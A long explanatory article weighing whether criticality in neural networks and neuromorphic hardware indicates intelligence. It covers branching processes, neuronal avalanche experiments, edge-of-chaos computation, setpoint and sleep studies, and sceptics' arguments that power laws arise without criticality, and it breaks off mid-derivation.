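# Whether criticality is an indicator of intelligence in neural and neuromorphic systems

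## What a critical point is and why it was linked to intelligence

In statistical physics, the study of how large numbers of simple parts behave together, a critical point is the setting at which a system passes from one kind of collective behaviour to another. A system is critical when it is at this point or, in practice, near it. In a network of neurons, the two kinds of behaviour can be activity that soon dies out and activity that spreads until something limits it. The critical brain hypothesis holds that brains operate close to such a point and process information best there. Engineers have applied the same idea to neuromorphic hardware, physical computing devices built to work in some respects like networks of neurons. If the hypothesis is right, measuring how near a system is to its critical point might also give a rough measure of what the system can do.

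The Danish physicist Per Bak proposed a version of this idea in 1992, according to Quanta Magazine's *Brains May Teeter Near Their Tipping Point*. Wilting and Priesemann (2019), in *25 years of criticality in neuroscience*, start their history with a 1994 paper on neural networks by Dunkelmann and Radons. Thousands of studies have followed, and Wilting and Priesemann found that the experimental results were still contradictory after 25 years.

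### Phase transitions

Iron is a standard example of a system with a critical point. Each atom acts as a tiny magnet. Neighbouring atoms tend to line up, but heat shakes them out of line. In cold iron, most atoms in a region point the same way, so the region has a net magnetisation. In hot iron, the directions cancel. As the temperature rises, the magnetisation shrinks smoothly until it reaches zero at a specific temperature. The change from magnetised to unmagnetised is a phase transition, and the temperature where it happens is the critical point. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity that moves the system towards or away from that point.

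Jensen (2021), in *What is critical about criticality*, gives the mathematics for the Ising model, a stripped-down magnet in which every site on a grid holds a spin of +1 or −1. The correlation between two spins a distance r apart follows

C(r) ∝ r^(−a) × e^(−r/ξ)

where a is a constant and ξ is the correlation length. Away from the critical temperature ξ is finite, and spins much farther apart than ξ are close to independent. As the temperature approaches the critical value, ξ grows without limit, the exponential factor goes to 1, and only r^(−a) remains. That remainder is a power law. Doubling the distance cuts the correlation by the same factor whether the starting distance is ten sites or ten thousand, so no distance is typical. Physicists call such a system scale-invariant.

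*A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis* (Sipling, Zhang and Di Ventra, 2026) stresses that the transition must be continuous; a system that jumps abruptly from one state to the other does not pass through a critical point. The correlation length ξ can become infinite only in an infinite system, so a brain or a chip, which has a finite number of parts, can be near a critical point but never exactly at one. The paper also points out that scale invariance, which all critical systems have, can occur without criticality, so power laws in brain recordings are open to other explanations.

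### The branching process

In the simplest model of criticality in a neural network, one active unit activates some number of other units in the next time step, each of those does the same, and so on until a step has no activity. The whole burst is called an avalanche, and its size is the total number of activations. The control parameter is the branching ratio, m, which is the average number of units that one active unit activates in the next step.

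Avalanches vary widely in size even in a network that is exactly critical, because m is only the average number of units that each active unit activates. Suppose each active unit connects to two others, and each connection transmits independently with probability one half. Then m is 1, but an active unit has a 25% chance of activating neither unit, a 50% chance of activating one, and a 25% chance of activating both. A quarter of all avalanches therefore end at their first unit, while a few become very large.

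Starting from one active unit, the expected activity is m after one step, m² after two and m³ after three. If m is below 1 the process is subcritical, and the expected total is a geometric series:

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

*Field-theoretic approach to the universality of branching processes* (2018) contains the same result for the mean avalanche size. If m is above 1, the process is supercritical. Some avalanches still die early by chance, but the expected activity grows at every step. In a real network, this growth continues until inhibition or a shortage of available units limits it. At m = 1, the expected activity stays constant and the mean avalanche size is infinite.

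The same arithmetic gives a timescale. After k steps the expected activity has fallen to m^k, which is an exponential decay, and the time it takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value is

τ = −Δt / ln m

where Δt is the length of a time step. Zierenberg, Wilting and Priesemann (2018), in *Homeostatic plasticity and external input shape neural network dynamics*, used steps of 4 milliseconds for experimental recordings. With that step the numbers come out as follows.

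| Branching ratio m | Mean avalanche size | Timescale τ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | about 38 ms |
| 0.98 | 50 | about 198 ms |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 398 ms |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | about 4,000 ms |

Raising m from 0.98 to 0.99 strengthens the connections by about 1%, but it doubles both the mean avalanche size and how long activity lingers. The network's sensitivity to a small extra input doubles too, because it is also proportional to 1/(1 − m), as *Between Perfectly Critical and Fully Irregular* explains. Judging a system's condition from m therefore requires measuring m to the second or third decimal place.

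The value of m also depends on the time step. A network whose activity fades with a timescale of 198 milliseconds has m = 0.98 in steps of 4 milliseconds, but the same network has m = 0.99 in steps of 2 milliseconds. Zierenberg and colleagues therefore treat the timescale as the invariant quantity. In the simulations in *Sampling effects and measurement overlap can bias the inference of neuronal avalanches* (2019), which ran in steps of 2 milliseconds, the measured timescale was about 19 milliseconds in a subcritical network and 1.6 seconds in one close to critical.

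The average size is a poor guide to how often large avalanches occur, but Jensen also gives the full distribution. The probability of an avalanche of size S falls as S^(−3/2) up to a cutoff and exponentially beyond it. Below the cutoff, an avalanche ten times as large is about 32 times as rare. The cutoff grows as 1/(1 − m)², faster than the mean size, so raising m from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the mean by ten and the cutoff by a hundred. At m = 1 the cutoff disappears, and avalanche durations also follow a power law, with exponent −2. Experimenters therefore had three numbers to look for in living tissue: −3/2 for sizes, −2 for durations and 1 for the branching ratio.

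### Avalanches in rat cortex

John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz looked for neuronal avalanches in 2003, in the experiment that made the criticality hypothesis popular. They grew seven slices of rat cortex in culture, each on a square grid of 60 electrodes spaced 0.2 millimetres apart. After about four weeks, they recorded each slice's spontaneous activity for at least ten hours. An electrode counted as active when its voltage dipped sharply past a threshold, a sign that many nearby neurons had fired together. Beggs and Plenz divided the recording into bins of a few milliseconds. They counted each unbroken run of bins with at least one active electrode, between two empty bins, as one avalanche. Its size was the number of electrodes active during it.

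Avalanche sizes followed a power law almost up to 60 electrodes. When the bins were as wide as the average gap between successive events, about 4 milliseconds, the exponent was −1.50. Durations fell off with an exponent near −2. Beggs and Plenz repeated the analysis with half and then a quarter of the electrodes, and the cutoff moved to match the number of electrodes left, so it reflected the size of the array rather than a property of the tissue. They estimated the branching ratio separately by comparing the number of active electrodes in the first two bins of each avalanche. It was 1.04 for avalanches that began at a single electrode and 0.90 for those that began at several, with a spread of 0.19 in each case.

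Treating the tissue with picrotoxin, a drug that blocks inhibition between neurons, destroyed the power law. Most bursts became either very small or large enough to cover the whole array, much as in epileptic tissue. This is better evidence than the exponent alone because it shows that the power law depended on the balance of excitation and inhibition and was not a fixed product of the recording method.

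The branching ratio is the weaker part of the result. Its spread of 0.19 around 1.04 covers every row of the table above, so it cannot distinguish a network with a mean avalanche of ten from one with a mean avalanche of a thousand. The exponent changed with bin width, and later experiments listed by Sipling and colleagues have found other values. The tissue was also unusual, because a slice in a dish receives no input from eyes, ears or other brain areas and stays silent for seconds between bursts. Wilting and Priesemann note that a working cortex is never silent for even several milliseconds.

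### From spreading activity to information

Criticality was linked to intelligence through information transmission. Quanta Magazine's *When Does the Brain Operate at Peak Performance?* explains the link with a guessing game. A network has ten layers of 40 neurons, and each layer can activate only the next. One player activates some neurons in the first layer, and the other sees how many are active in the last layer and tries to guess how many were active in the first.

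The guesser's accuracy depends on the branching ratio, m. Nine steps separate the first layer from the last. With m = 0.5, twelve active neurons in the first layer lead on average to about 0.02 in the last, so the last layer is nearly always blank. With m = 1.5, a single active neuron would lead to about 38, enough to fill most of the last layer, so the guesser cannot tell whether one neuron or forty were active at the start. With m = 1, twelve active neurons at the start might lead to anywhere from nine to fifteen at the end, so the guesser can come close. The last layer therefore carries the most bits of information about the first near the critical point. Being slightly below that point matters more in deeper networks. With m = 0.9, twelve active neurons lead on average to between four and five after nine steps, but to almost none after a hundred.

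Beggs and Plenz simulated a version of this with 6 to 14 units in each of three or four layers, and varied the branching ratio from 0.1 to 3. Transmission peaked at a ratio of 1.1 on average, and the peak moved towards 1.04 as they added units. Other modellers found more quantities that peak at criticality. Wilting and Priesemann list several, including the dynamic range (the span of input strengths that a network can tell apart), information storage and the variety of input-output mappings that a network can produce. A long timescale is also useful because it gives a network more time to combine one input with the next.

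An intelligent system would presumably need these properties, but they are not enough to make a system intelligent. A telephone cable, for example, transmits information very well but is not intelligent. In *Theoretical foundations of studying criticality in the brain*, Tian, Tan and colleagues (2023) accept that considerable evidence supports the hypothesis in general, but they describe its functional benefits as "frequently misconceived or unduly generalized".

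### The edge of chaos

A separate line of work in computer science reached a similar conclusion. In *Computation at the Edge of Chaos*, Langton (1990) studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells where each cell updates its state by a fixed rule that depends only on its own state and those of its neighbours. He asked which rules could support computation, which he took to require storing, transmitting and modifying information.

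Langton sorted the rules by a single number, λ, the fraction of entries in the rule table that lead to any state other than a designated quiet state. In his one-dimensional examples, each cell had four possible states and a neighbourhood of five cells, so the table had 4⁵ = 1,024 entries. At very low λ, all activity on a ring of 128 cells died within a step or two. As λ rose, the pattern took longer to settle, with about 60 steps at λ = 0.40 and almost 1,000 at 0.45. At higher values the dynamics became disordered. Langton found the most complex behaviour near the transition, where structures lasted long enough to store information and moved far enough to carry it. He hypothesised that computation can arise spontaneously in physical systems close to such a transition. The survey supports the claim that the information storage and transmission needed for computation are found near the transition,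 but it did not test whether the rules there were better at any particular task.

The edge of chaos is the boundary between ordered dynamics, where a small difference between two copies of a system shrinks over time, and chaotic dynamics, where it grows. The largest Lyapunov exponent is the average rate of this growth. It is negative when the dynamics are ordered, positive when they are chaotic and zero at the edge.

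The edge of chaos and the avalanche transition are different critical points, though writers often treat them as one. The branching ratio concerns the amount of activity, and the Lyapunov exponent concerns what happens to small differences in its pattern. Jensen notes that a single variable can be chaotic, as in the logistic map, a one-line equation for insect population size, whereas the critical state of statistical physics strictly needs infinitely many parts. *Quasi-universal scaling in mouse-brain neuronal activity stems from edge-of-instability critical dynamics* (2021) draws the distinction in terms of modes, the separate patterns that together make up a network's activity. At the avalanche transition, one mode, the overall level of activity, is about to become unstable. At the edge of chaos, many modes are close to instability at once, and the overall level can stay fairly steady.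 A network could in principle meet both conditions.

In simulations with realistic neurons, the avalanche critical point often does not coincide with the edge of chaos. Kanders and Stoop (2016), in *Is cortical criticality unique?*, built a network of 128 model neurons and strengthened its connections until its avalanches passed several tests of criticality. The largest Lyapunov exponent, which is zero at the edge of chaos, was 17.8 per second at that point. It was practically the same when the network was subcritical, so the network was already chaotic before it reached the avalanche transition. Much of the chaos came from one neuron that fired on its own, which makes the example rather special. Kanders, Lorimer and colleagues (2017), in *Robust transformations of firing patterns for neural networks*, later varied the neurons and the wiring across many networks and again found one avalanche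 critical point with no edge of chaos at the same place. Calling a system "critical" is therefore incomplete without naming the transition.

### What counts as intelligence

The edge of chaos matters for hardware mainly because of reservoir computing, in which an engineer feeds a signal into a fixed dynamic network, records the responses at many points, and trains only a simple readout that combines them. The network, or reservoir, has to respond differently to different inputs, which very ordered dynamics fail to do, and similarly to similar inputs, which chaotic dynamics fail to do. A setting near the edge therefore looks promising. Kanders and Stoop object that the readout does the real computing, while the reservoir just spreads the input out into many signals.

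Neuromorphic hardware is a natural place to try this. In *Neuromorphic Intelligence*, van Gerven (2025) describes the field as aiming to reproduce the brain's efficiency, flexibility and adaptability in artificial systems. Some neuromorphic devices are conventional chips with an unusual design, while others, such as nanowire networks, assemble themselves. Researchers put a drop of liquid containing tiny wires on an insulating surface, and the wires settle into a tangle whose junctions change resistance with use. Rager and Webster, in *Safety of Self-Assembled Neuromorphic Hardware*, point out that every such device has its own arrangement of wires. Engineers can't train one by adjusting each junction, so it is well suited to use as a reservoir, which needs no internal training. In work that the University of Sydney (2021) publicised, a nanowire network's output became chaotic and useless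 when a signal overwhelmed the network, and was most useful at the edge of that state.

"Intelligence" has to mean something different for people, simulated networks and hardware. In people it usually means a score on reasoning tests, which measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems with little prior knowledge. A simulated network can be judged only by its performance on the task the researcher sets, such as the share of images it classifies correctly. For hardware, the range of tasks that one device can do well is a better measure than a single score, because a device that recognises handwritten digits may be bad at predicting a signal. Evidence based on one of these measures does not automatically apply to the others, so a correlation between criticality and test scores in people would be little evidence about intelligence in a network of silver wires.

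Whether a system is critical, whether criticality helps it, and whether a measurement of its criticality indicates its ability are separate questions. People, for example, function best near a body temperature of 37 °C and a high fever impairs them, but body temperature doesn't indicate who is better at chess, because it is nearly the same in all healthy people. Something similar could be true of brains. According to Quanta Magazine, Priesemann's method for estimating the branching ratio gave 0.98 or 0.99 in rats, cats and monkeys alike, although those animals differ greatly in what they can learn to do. A measurement of criticality could also correlate with ability even if criticality had no benefit, for instance if tiredness both lowered test scores and moved the brain away from its critical point. Rager and Webster, who suggest that criticality may indicate intelligence in nanowire networks,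 add that the relation between the two is not yet clear.

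## The view that capable networks keep themselves near a critical point

Some supporters of the critical brain hypothesis think that brains actively keep themselves near a critical point. In their view, criticality is a setpoint that the body restores after a disturbance, much as it restores its temperature. A healthy brain would then be close to critical because evolution favoured brains that compute well, and a brain that drifted away would work less well until it returned.

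*Criticality as a signature of healthy neural systems* (Massobrio, de Arcangelis, Plenz and colleagues, 2015) traces the hypothesis to the premise that a critical brain can adapt fastest and most flexibly to an unpredictable environment, citing a review by the physicist Dante Chialvo. Beggs has since written a book, *The Cortex and the Critical Point*, and he discussed with The Transmitter (2025) how brains might treat criticality as a setpoint.

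Keith Hengen, a biologist at Washington University in St. Louis, and Woodrow Shew, a physicist at the University of Arkansas who trained in Plenz's laboratory, make the most ambitious case for this view. In an interview with Middlebrooks (2025), *Keith Hengen and Woodrow Shew explore criticality and cognition*, Hengen notes that genes cannot anticipate most of what a person will have to learn, or which neurons will need to work together to learn it. The network therefore has to be able to link any pair of neurons, and he argues that only a network close to critical can do this. Once a skill is learned, the brain can repeat it with a much simpler pattern of activity, so Hengen expects a basketball player's brain to leave criticality during a practised jump shot and return to it afterwards. He compares the near-critical brain to a fighter jet, which can turn faster than an airliner because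 it is barely stable.

### Why several useful quantities peak near the critical point

The argument depends on criticality being good for many kinds of computation at once. One well-understood benefit is a wide dynamic range, the span of input strengths that produce distinguishable responses. In *Optimal Dynamical Range of Excitable Networks at Criticality* (2006), Kinouchi and Copelli simulated a network of 100,000 units, each with ten neighbours on average. A resting unit becomes active when an outside stimulus or an active neighbour excites it, and then cannot respond again for a few time steps. The control parameter is the branching ratio, m.

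Dynamic range has an exact definition. Take the network's activity without any stimulus as 0% and its activity under an overwhelming stimulus as 100%. If r₁₀ and r₉₀ are the stimulus strengths that bring activity to 10% and 90% of the way between the two, the dynamic range in decibels is

Δ = 10 log₁₀(r₉₀ / r₁₀)

Every 10 decibels therefore means a tenfold wider range of stimuli.

When m = 0, the units do not affect one another, and a weak stimulus excites too few of them to register. As m rises, each unit the stimulus excites sets off others, so weak stimuli produce larger responses. Responses to strong stimuli grow little, because most units are already active or recovering. The lower limit, r₁₀, therefore falls much more than the upper limit, r₉₀, and the range widens. Once m passes 1, activity continues without any stimulus, and this background activity hides weak stimuli, so the range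 narrows again.

Kinouchi and Copelli also derived an equation for the average activity. With ten neighbours per unit and a cycle of five states (rest, activity and three steps of recovery), it gives these values:

| Branching ratio m | r₉₀ / r₁₀ | Dynamic range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 16.7 dB |
| 0.5 | 78 | 18.9 dB |
| 0.9 | 219 | 23.4 dB |
| 0.99 | 394 | 26.0 dB |
| 1 | 433 | 26.4 dB |
| 1.2 | 155 | 21.9 dB |
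| 1.5 | 90 | 19.6 dB |

The critical network covers a range about nine times as wide as the unconnected units do. Below the critical point, the response to weak stimuli grows in proportion to the stimulus, but at the critical point it grows with the square root, so a stimulus a hundred times as strong produces a response only ten times as large. Kinouchi and Copelli suggested that smell works this way. A single olfactory receptor neuron has a dynamic range of about 10 decibels, while the glomeruli, the brain structures where many such neurons' signals converge, have a range of about 30 decibels.

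Experiments on living brains provide some support for this view. Gautam, Hoang and colleagues (2015), in *Maximizing Sensory Dynamic Range by Tuning the Cortical State to Criticality*, recorded the cortex of anaesthetised rats while stimulating their whiskers. The state of the cortex varied between weakly correlated activity with small fluctuations and strongly correlated activity with large ones. Dynamic range was greatest in one state along this continuum.

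Information transmission also peaks near the critical point, as the guessing game with ten layers of neurons illustrated. Mutual information measures it as the amount by which knowing the stimulus reduces uncertainty about the response:

I = H(response) − H(response given the stimulus)

where H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. The first term is small if activity always dies out or always saturates, and the second is large if the same stimulus leads to very different responses. Fosque, Shew and colleagues (2025), in *Two views of the brain are reconciled by a unifying principle*, measured mutual information in four simulated systems, each with a single noisy variable. They applied brief pulses of six sizes and checked how much the system's state revealed about the pulse between 1 and 19 seconds later. In all four, mutual information grew as the system approached its transition.

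The third benefit is longer memory. Activity lasts longer as a system approaches its critical point. In the noise-free systems that Fosque and colleagues analysed, the decay can change from exponential to a power law at that point. Suppose one system's response decays exponentially with a timescale of one second, and another's falls in proportion to 1/t. Between one and ten seconds after the stimulus, the first response shrinks by a factor of about 8,000 and the second by a factor of ten.

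Near-critical networks can also produce a wider variety of activity. *Criticality Maximizes Complexity in Neural Tissue* reports that the complexity of activity peaked near a model's critical point, and that most recordings of real neural tissue gave branching ratios near 1. Wilkerson (2026), in *Functional Percolation*, studied variety more directly in random networks of 10,000 units. He chose five units as inputs, ran the network on all 32 combinations of on and off, and recorded the responses of every other unit. Each unit's 32 responses define one logical function of the inputs. With very few connections, the network consists of small, disconnected groups, and few units can combine several inputs. Once units have about one connection each on average, a large connected group starts to form among the small ones, and the number of different functions rises sharply.

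In Wilkerson's model, the benefits also did not all peak together. The entropy of the responses was highest slightly above the transition, but transfer entropy, which measures how much units influence one another over time, kept rising as he added connections. His transition also depends on the number of connections, whereas Kinouchi and Copelli varied connection strength. These models make it plausible that a network near a critical point is good at many things, but they do not establish that a single setting is best for all of them.

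### The setpoint hypothesis

Hengen and Shew (2025) argue in *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?* that development, learning and the mechanisms that stabilise neural activity all bring the brain towards criticality. Brains differ from one another and change constantly, so a shared target would explain how such different arrangements of neurons can all work well.

One old objection is that a living brain is too messy to stay at an exact mathematical point. Shew gave Middlebrooks two answers. The first is that a brain has thousands of parameters, so many combinations of them are critical. For example, stronger excitation may leave a network critical if inhibition strengthens too. This makes critical settings easier to find, but the brain still has to correct any change that upsets the balance. The second answer is stronger: the benefits fade gradually with distance from the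 critical point. In the table above, a network with m = 0.99 has almost the full dynamic range, and one with m = 0.9 still covers half the peak ratio of stimulus strengths.

A brain also needs a signal of which way to adjust. Kinouchi and Copelli suggested that activity in the absence of input could be that signal, since only a supercritical network sustains it in their model. A network that weakened its connections whenever it was active without input would move back towards the critical point, without any part of the brain having to calculate a branching ratio.

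To find out how well experiments support the hypothesis, Shew ran a systematic literature search. He told Middlebrooks that it returned about 3,000 papers, which he excluded one by one until about 320 were left. He believes that these include every paper reporting experimental evidence for criticality in neural systems. In a meta-analysis of 143 datasets from papers published between 2003 and 2024, Hengen and Shew concluded that a long-standing controversy in the field was the product of "a simple methodological choice" that had no bearing on the underlying dynamics. If so, studies seemed to disagree about the brain mostly because of how researchers analysed their data. Shew also thinks that earlier researchers should have asked how far a brain was from a critical point rather than whether it was at one, since the strict answer to the latter is always no.

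The meta-analysis can show that signs of criticality are common and that conflicting results are easier to reconcile than they looked, but it cannot show that brains regulate criticality, because that requires disturbing a brain and seeing whether it recovers. It also cannot show that the signs have only one cause, because pooling datasets does not remove an error they share. *Exploring the role of criticality in neural systems*, a 2026 editorial, describes work by Li and colleagues in which changing how they grouped and processed data from a network with fixed dynamics could heavily distort the measured exponents. Publication bias is also possible, because researchers who look for criticality and find nothing may be less likely to publish.

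### Disturbing the visual cortex

The best-known test of the setpoint hypothesis disturbed the brain. Ma, Turrigiano and colleagues recorded neurons in the visual cortex of freely moving rats for nine days (*Cortical Circuit Dynamics Are Homeostatically Tuned to Criticality In Vivo*, 2019). Most earlier recordings had lasted no more than a few hours, according to *Brain tunes itself to criticality, maximizing information processing*, a news release from Washington University in St. Louis.

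Their test relied on a relation between avalanche exponents, which is harder to satisfy by accident than a single power law. If the probability of an avalanche falls with exponent −a for size and −b for duration, then in a critical system the average size of avalanches should grow as their duration raised to the power

(b − 1) / (a − 1)

For the branching process, a is 3/2 and b is 2, so the predicted power is 2. Avalanches that last twice as long should therefore be four times as large. The gap between the predicted and measured powers indicates how far the system is from criticality.

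The rats' visual cortex normally stayed close to criticality in both light and darkness. When the researchers blocked vision in one eye, the network moved away from criticality before the neurons' firing rates changed, so a drop in activity could not explain the shift. Firing rates fell about a day later, when the network was already returning to criticality. The network recovered its critical statistics within 48 hours, more than 30 hours before firing rates recovered.

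Criticality returned to its old value while the eye was still covered, as would be expected if the network had a setpoint. It also recovered before firing rates did, which should not have happened if it were only a by-product of normal firing rates. In the researchers' computer models, the recovery depended on inhibitory neurons. This suggests a possible mechanism, but the experiment did not manipulate those neurons to test it.

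Ma and colleagues conclude that criticality is "consistent with a homeostatic set point", which is weaker than saying that the brain regulates criticality itself. The brain might instead regulate the balance of excitation and inhibition, with criticality as a side effect. Slowly changing energy supplies in neurons might also produce similar statistics without any critical point. The experiment tracked the state of the network, and its recovery does not show that the rats saw any better.

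*Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination* compared network state with function. The researchers kept a turtle's brain and eyes alive outside the body and suddenly switched from darkness to a film. The visual cortex first responded with an intense burst of activity, far from criticality, and then settled near criticality as the film went on. This return to criticality fits the setpoint view, though it made the cortex's activity better for distinguishing between stimuli and worse for detecting that there was a stimulus at all.

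### Sleep

Hengen also argues that the central purpose of sleep is to restore criticality. He told WashU that experience and memory gradually change the brain during the day, pulling it away from its best state for computing. In continuous recordings of rats over 10 to 14 days, waking experience progressively disrupted criticality and sleep restored it. The size of the deviation was also a better predictor of when the animals would sleep and wake than slow-wave activity, the usual measure of how much sleep an animal needs.

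Sleep could restore criticality even if the sleeping brain is not itself critical. Hengen told Middlebrooks that D2, a new measure developed by Shew's group, shows the brain farther from criticality during non-REM sleep than during waking, whereas an older measure based on avalanches does not. Both measures indicate that sleep restores criticality.

Studies of people also find that signs of criticality change with lack of sleep. *Decline of long-range temporal correlations in the human brain during sustained wakefulness* reports that long-range temporal correlations in people's EEG recordings weakened the longer they stayed awake, meaning that the influence of fluctuations on later activity faded faster. In *Inhibitory Decay and Supercritical Brain Dynamics During Sleep Deprivation*, researchers scanned 26 people seven times during 36 hours without sleep. The average branching ratio rose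 from 0.98 to 1.08, so their brains appeared to move from slightly below the critical point to above it. The change was largest in visual and sensorimotor areas, while the limbic network, which is involved in emotion and memory, stayed close to criticality.

These results make it likely that sleep affects whatever the measures of criticality detect. They are weaker evidence that restoring criticality is the purpose of sleep, because sleep also changes hormones, connections between neurons and the chemistry of the brain, among other things. To test that idea, an experiment would have to restore criticality without sleep, or let the animal sleep while preventing criticality from returning, and then measure whether the animal's abilities recovered.

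### Critical transitions in standard models

Fosque and colleagues, including Hengen and Shew, offer a more theoretical argument. They reason that if all brains need criticality, every successful model of how neurons interact should be capable of it. But the usual physics of critical points applies to systems with very many parts, and many influential models have only a few variables. The researchers therefore extended the definition to call a system critical if it is at a boundary between two kinds of behaviour and its activity has no typical scale in time.

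For systems with few variables, such a boundary is a bifurcation, a parameter value at which the possible long-term behaviours change. Some bifurcations don't meet the new definition. Others do but would be dangerous for a brain, because a small disturbance could send activity to a distant state or make it grow without limit. Three types meet the definition without this danger. In the first, silence gives way to sustained activity, as in the branching process at m = 1. In the second, steady activity begins to oscillate gently. In the third, one stable state splits into two.

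The researchers then surveyed well-known models, including the Wilson–Cowan model of excitatory and inhibitory populations, the Kuramoto model of synchronizing oscillators, and networks of spiking neurons. They found critical bifurcations in all the standard models of interacting populations, although simple feed-forward networks only approximate one when they have very many layers. Models of single neurons can work without a critical bifurcation. Fosque and colleagues take this as support for the view that any model of a brain larger than one neuron must be critical, or at least able to become critical.

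This is modest evidence for the setpoint view. A model can contain a critical transition without operating near it, just as water has a boiling point but is usually not boiling. Theorists also tend to choose models that can behave in several ways, which almost guarantees boundaries between those behaviours. The more useful part of the work is its prediction that, after a strong, brief stimulus, a network at a critical bifurcation should return to its normal activity along a power law, with an exponent of −1 for the transition from silence to sustained activity and −1/2 for the split into two states. Fosque and colleagues note that nobody has directly tested this in a neural system.

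### From a setpoint to an indicator

In WashU's *A unified theory of the mind*, Hengen says that brains "need to reach criticality to think, remember and learn". If criticality supports computation in general, and some brains are closer to it than others, the closer ones should be more capable. Hengen accordingly expects children who are closer to criticality from birth to be better learners, and he and Shew told Middlebrooks that a measure of criticality could serve as a biomarker for cognition. He also said that he would be proved wrong, and would have to give up these projects, if children with higher IQs turned out to be farther from criticality.

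Hengen described two animal results that support the inference. In the first, a colleague showed ferrets the same moving pattern for hours and measured how far neurons in their visual cortex shifted towards it. The closer an animal had been to criticality beforehand, the larger the shift, and distance from criticality accounted for 99% of the variation between animals. A fit this close is very unusual in biology and may reflect a small number of ferrets. In the second, Hengen's laboratory strengthened near-critical dynamics in mice by altering their sleep, and the mice learned complex tasks, such as hunting cockroaches, in about a fifth of the usual time. He had not published the method when he described it, and better sleep could have helped the mice in other ways.

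Even if criticality is necessary for good function, it may not measure how capable a brain or network is. Hengen thinks that mice and people have the same kind of criticality and that people can do more because their brains are larger. Similarly, he thinks an artificial network with 10,000 neurons can handle harder tasks than one with 1,000, even if both are critical. His group also found that tuning a reservoir computer to criticality helped when the difficulty of the task suited the size of the network. Tuning made no difference when the task was far too hard, and the network could solve a trivial task without being near criticality.

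Another difficulty is that networks at noticeably different distances from criticality can perform almost equally well. In Kinouchi and Copelli's model, raising m from 0.99 to 1 widens the range of stimuli by only about a tenth. The more reliably healthy brains return to the setpoint, the less they differ in their distance from criticality, and the less any remaining difference can explain about their abilities. A brain may also not have a single distance from criticality. Stefens, Rajpal and colleagues (2026), in *Arousal-informed neuronal avalanches operate near criticality*, found several overlapping subnetworks in the visual cortex of awake mice, each at its own distance from the critical point.

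A measure of criticality might still be useful for following one person over time, since illness or tiredness could push the brain well away from its normal state. The sleep-deprivation study, which tested something close to this, found that changes in criticality followed how sleepy the 26 volunteers felt as they stayed awake, but were largely unrelated to how often their attention lapsed on a reaction test.

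## The view that the signs of criticality have other causes

Sceptics of the critical brain hypothesis mostly accept that brain recordings contain power laws, but they doubt that a critical point produces them. All critical systems are scale-invariant, but so are some systems that are not critical. In an early example from 1957, George Miller showed that a monkey hitting typewriter keys at random would produce "words" whose frequencies follow a power law, much as the words of a real language do. *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality* (Touboul and Destexhe, 2015) compares the power laws in brain activity to the monkey's text, which has some of the statistics of real writing but no meaning.

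The opposite mistake is also possible, because a strict statistical test for a power law could reject a system that is critical. Taylor, Hartley and colleagues (2013), in *Identification of Criticality in Neuronal Avalanches*, studied a model network that was critical by design and calculated its exact distribution of avalanche sizes. The distribution was scale-free over a limited range, but it was not a true power law because the network was finite.

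### The relation between the exponents

Because power laws are so easy to produce, researchers turned to a stricter test, the relation between exponents that Ma and colleagues used on rats' visual cortex. If a and b are the exponents for avalanche size and duration, and mean size grows as duration to the power γ, the test is whether

γ = (b − 1) / (a − 1)

This relation follows if an avalanche's size depends closely on its duration. The chance that an avalanche lasts longer than T falls as T^(−(b − 1)), and the chance that it is larger than S falls as S^(−(a − 1)). The avalanches that last longer than T are also the ones larger than about T^γ, so the two chances must fall in proportion. Putting S = T^γ gives γ(a − 1) = b − 1. In a critical branching process, for example, avalanches that last ten times as long are a hundred times as large, and the chance of exceeding that duration or that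 size is ten times smaller.

The argument requires power laws and a close link between size and duration, but not a critical point. Sipling and colleagues likewise point out that the relation holds in scale-invariant systems regardless of what causes the scale invariance.

Touboul and Destexhe had proposed the exponent relation as a way to tell critical systems from others. They simulated the Brunel model, a standard network of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, in a state where bursts and silences alternate irregularly. The network was well away from any transition, and it recovered from a disturbance within a few milliseconds, whereas a critical network recovers slowly. Avalanche sizes and durations nevertheless followed power laws with exponents close to −3/2 and −2. Avalanches of different durations also had the same average shape after rescaling, which many researchers treat as another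 sign of criticality. Only the exponent relation failed, since it predicted a γ of 2.64 and the measured value was 1.50.

In 2019 the physicist Mauro Copelli and his colleagues applied the test to anaesthetised rats. Quanta Magazine's *Do Brains Operate at a Tipping Point?* reports that the exponents satisfied the relation when the rats' neurons fired with moderate synchrony, a result Beggs called "a smoking gun". The transition was between synchronous and incoherent firing, whereas the original hypothesis proposed one between low and high activity. The exponents also satisfied the relation at times in freely moving mice, but the mice spent most of their time away from that state.

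In *Is There Sufficient Evidence for Criticality in Cortical Systems?*, Destexhe and Touboul (2021) then applied the analysis used on the rat data to two non-critical models. Experimenters record few very large avalanches because these are rare, so they fit power laws only up to a cutoff. With cutoffs like those in the rat study, both models satisfied the relation for many combinations of cutoff values. In these models, the relation fails among the largest avalanches, which experiments capture worst. Sipling and colleagues cite the earlier paper as evidence that non-critical systems can satisfy the relation, but that evidence comes from the 2021 paper.

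Beggs (2022), in *Addressing skepticism of the critical brain hypothesis*, gives an even simpler example, although he defends the hypothesis. He simulated two billion coin flips, adding one to a running total for each head and subtracting one for each tail, and treated every excursion from zero as an avalanche. The exponents satisfied the relation to within 2.9%.

The relation also holds in a system with a known critical point. In *Simulating neural network criticality and resource dynamics with Rydberg gases*, Mischke, Ott and colleagues (2026) used a cloud of ultracold atoms in which an excited atom can excite others at a certain distance, much as one neuron activates others. They could move the cloud through its transition by changing its density. Near the critical density, the measured γ was 1.77, and the value predicted from the relation was about 1.82. Correlations between excitations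 also peaked close to the transition. A critical system can therefore be expected to satisfy the relation, but a series of coin flips can satisfy it too.

### Hidden inputs

Unconnected neurons can produce avalanches whose sizes and durations follow power laws if the neurons share an input. Touboul and Destexhe simulated 2,000 such neurons, which fired independently but at a common, randomly changing rate. The exponents were near −3/2 for size and −2 for duration.

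The mathematics explains why. Suppose the common rate changes slowly, and let x be the chance that the whole network is silent in a given time bin. While x stays fixed, the probability of an avalanche lasting T bins falls exponentially, as (1 − x)^T. But x drifts as the rate changes, so a long recording mixes many different exponentials. For a large network, the mixture is proportional to

∫₀¹ x(1 − x)^T dx = 1 / ((T + 1)(T + 2))

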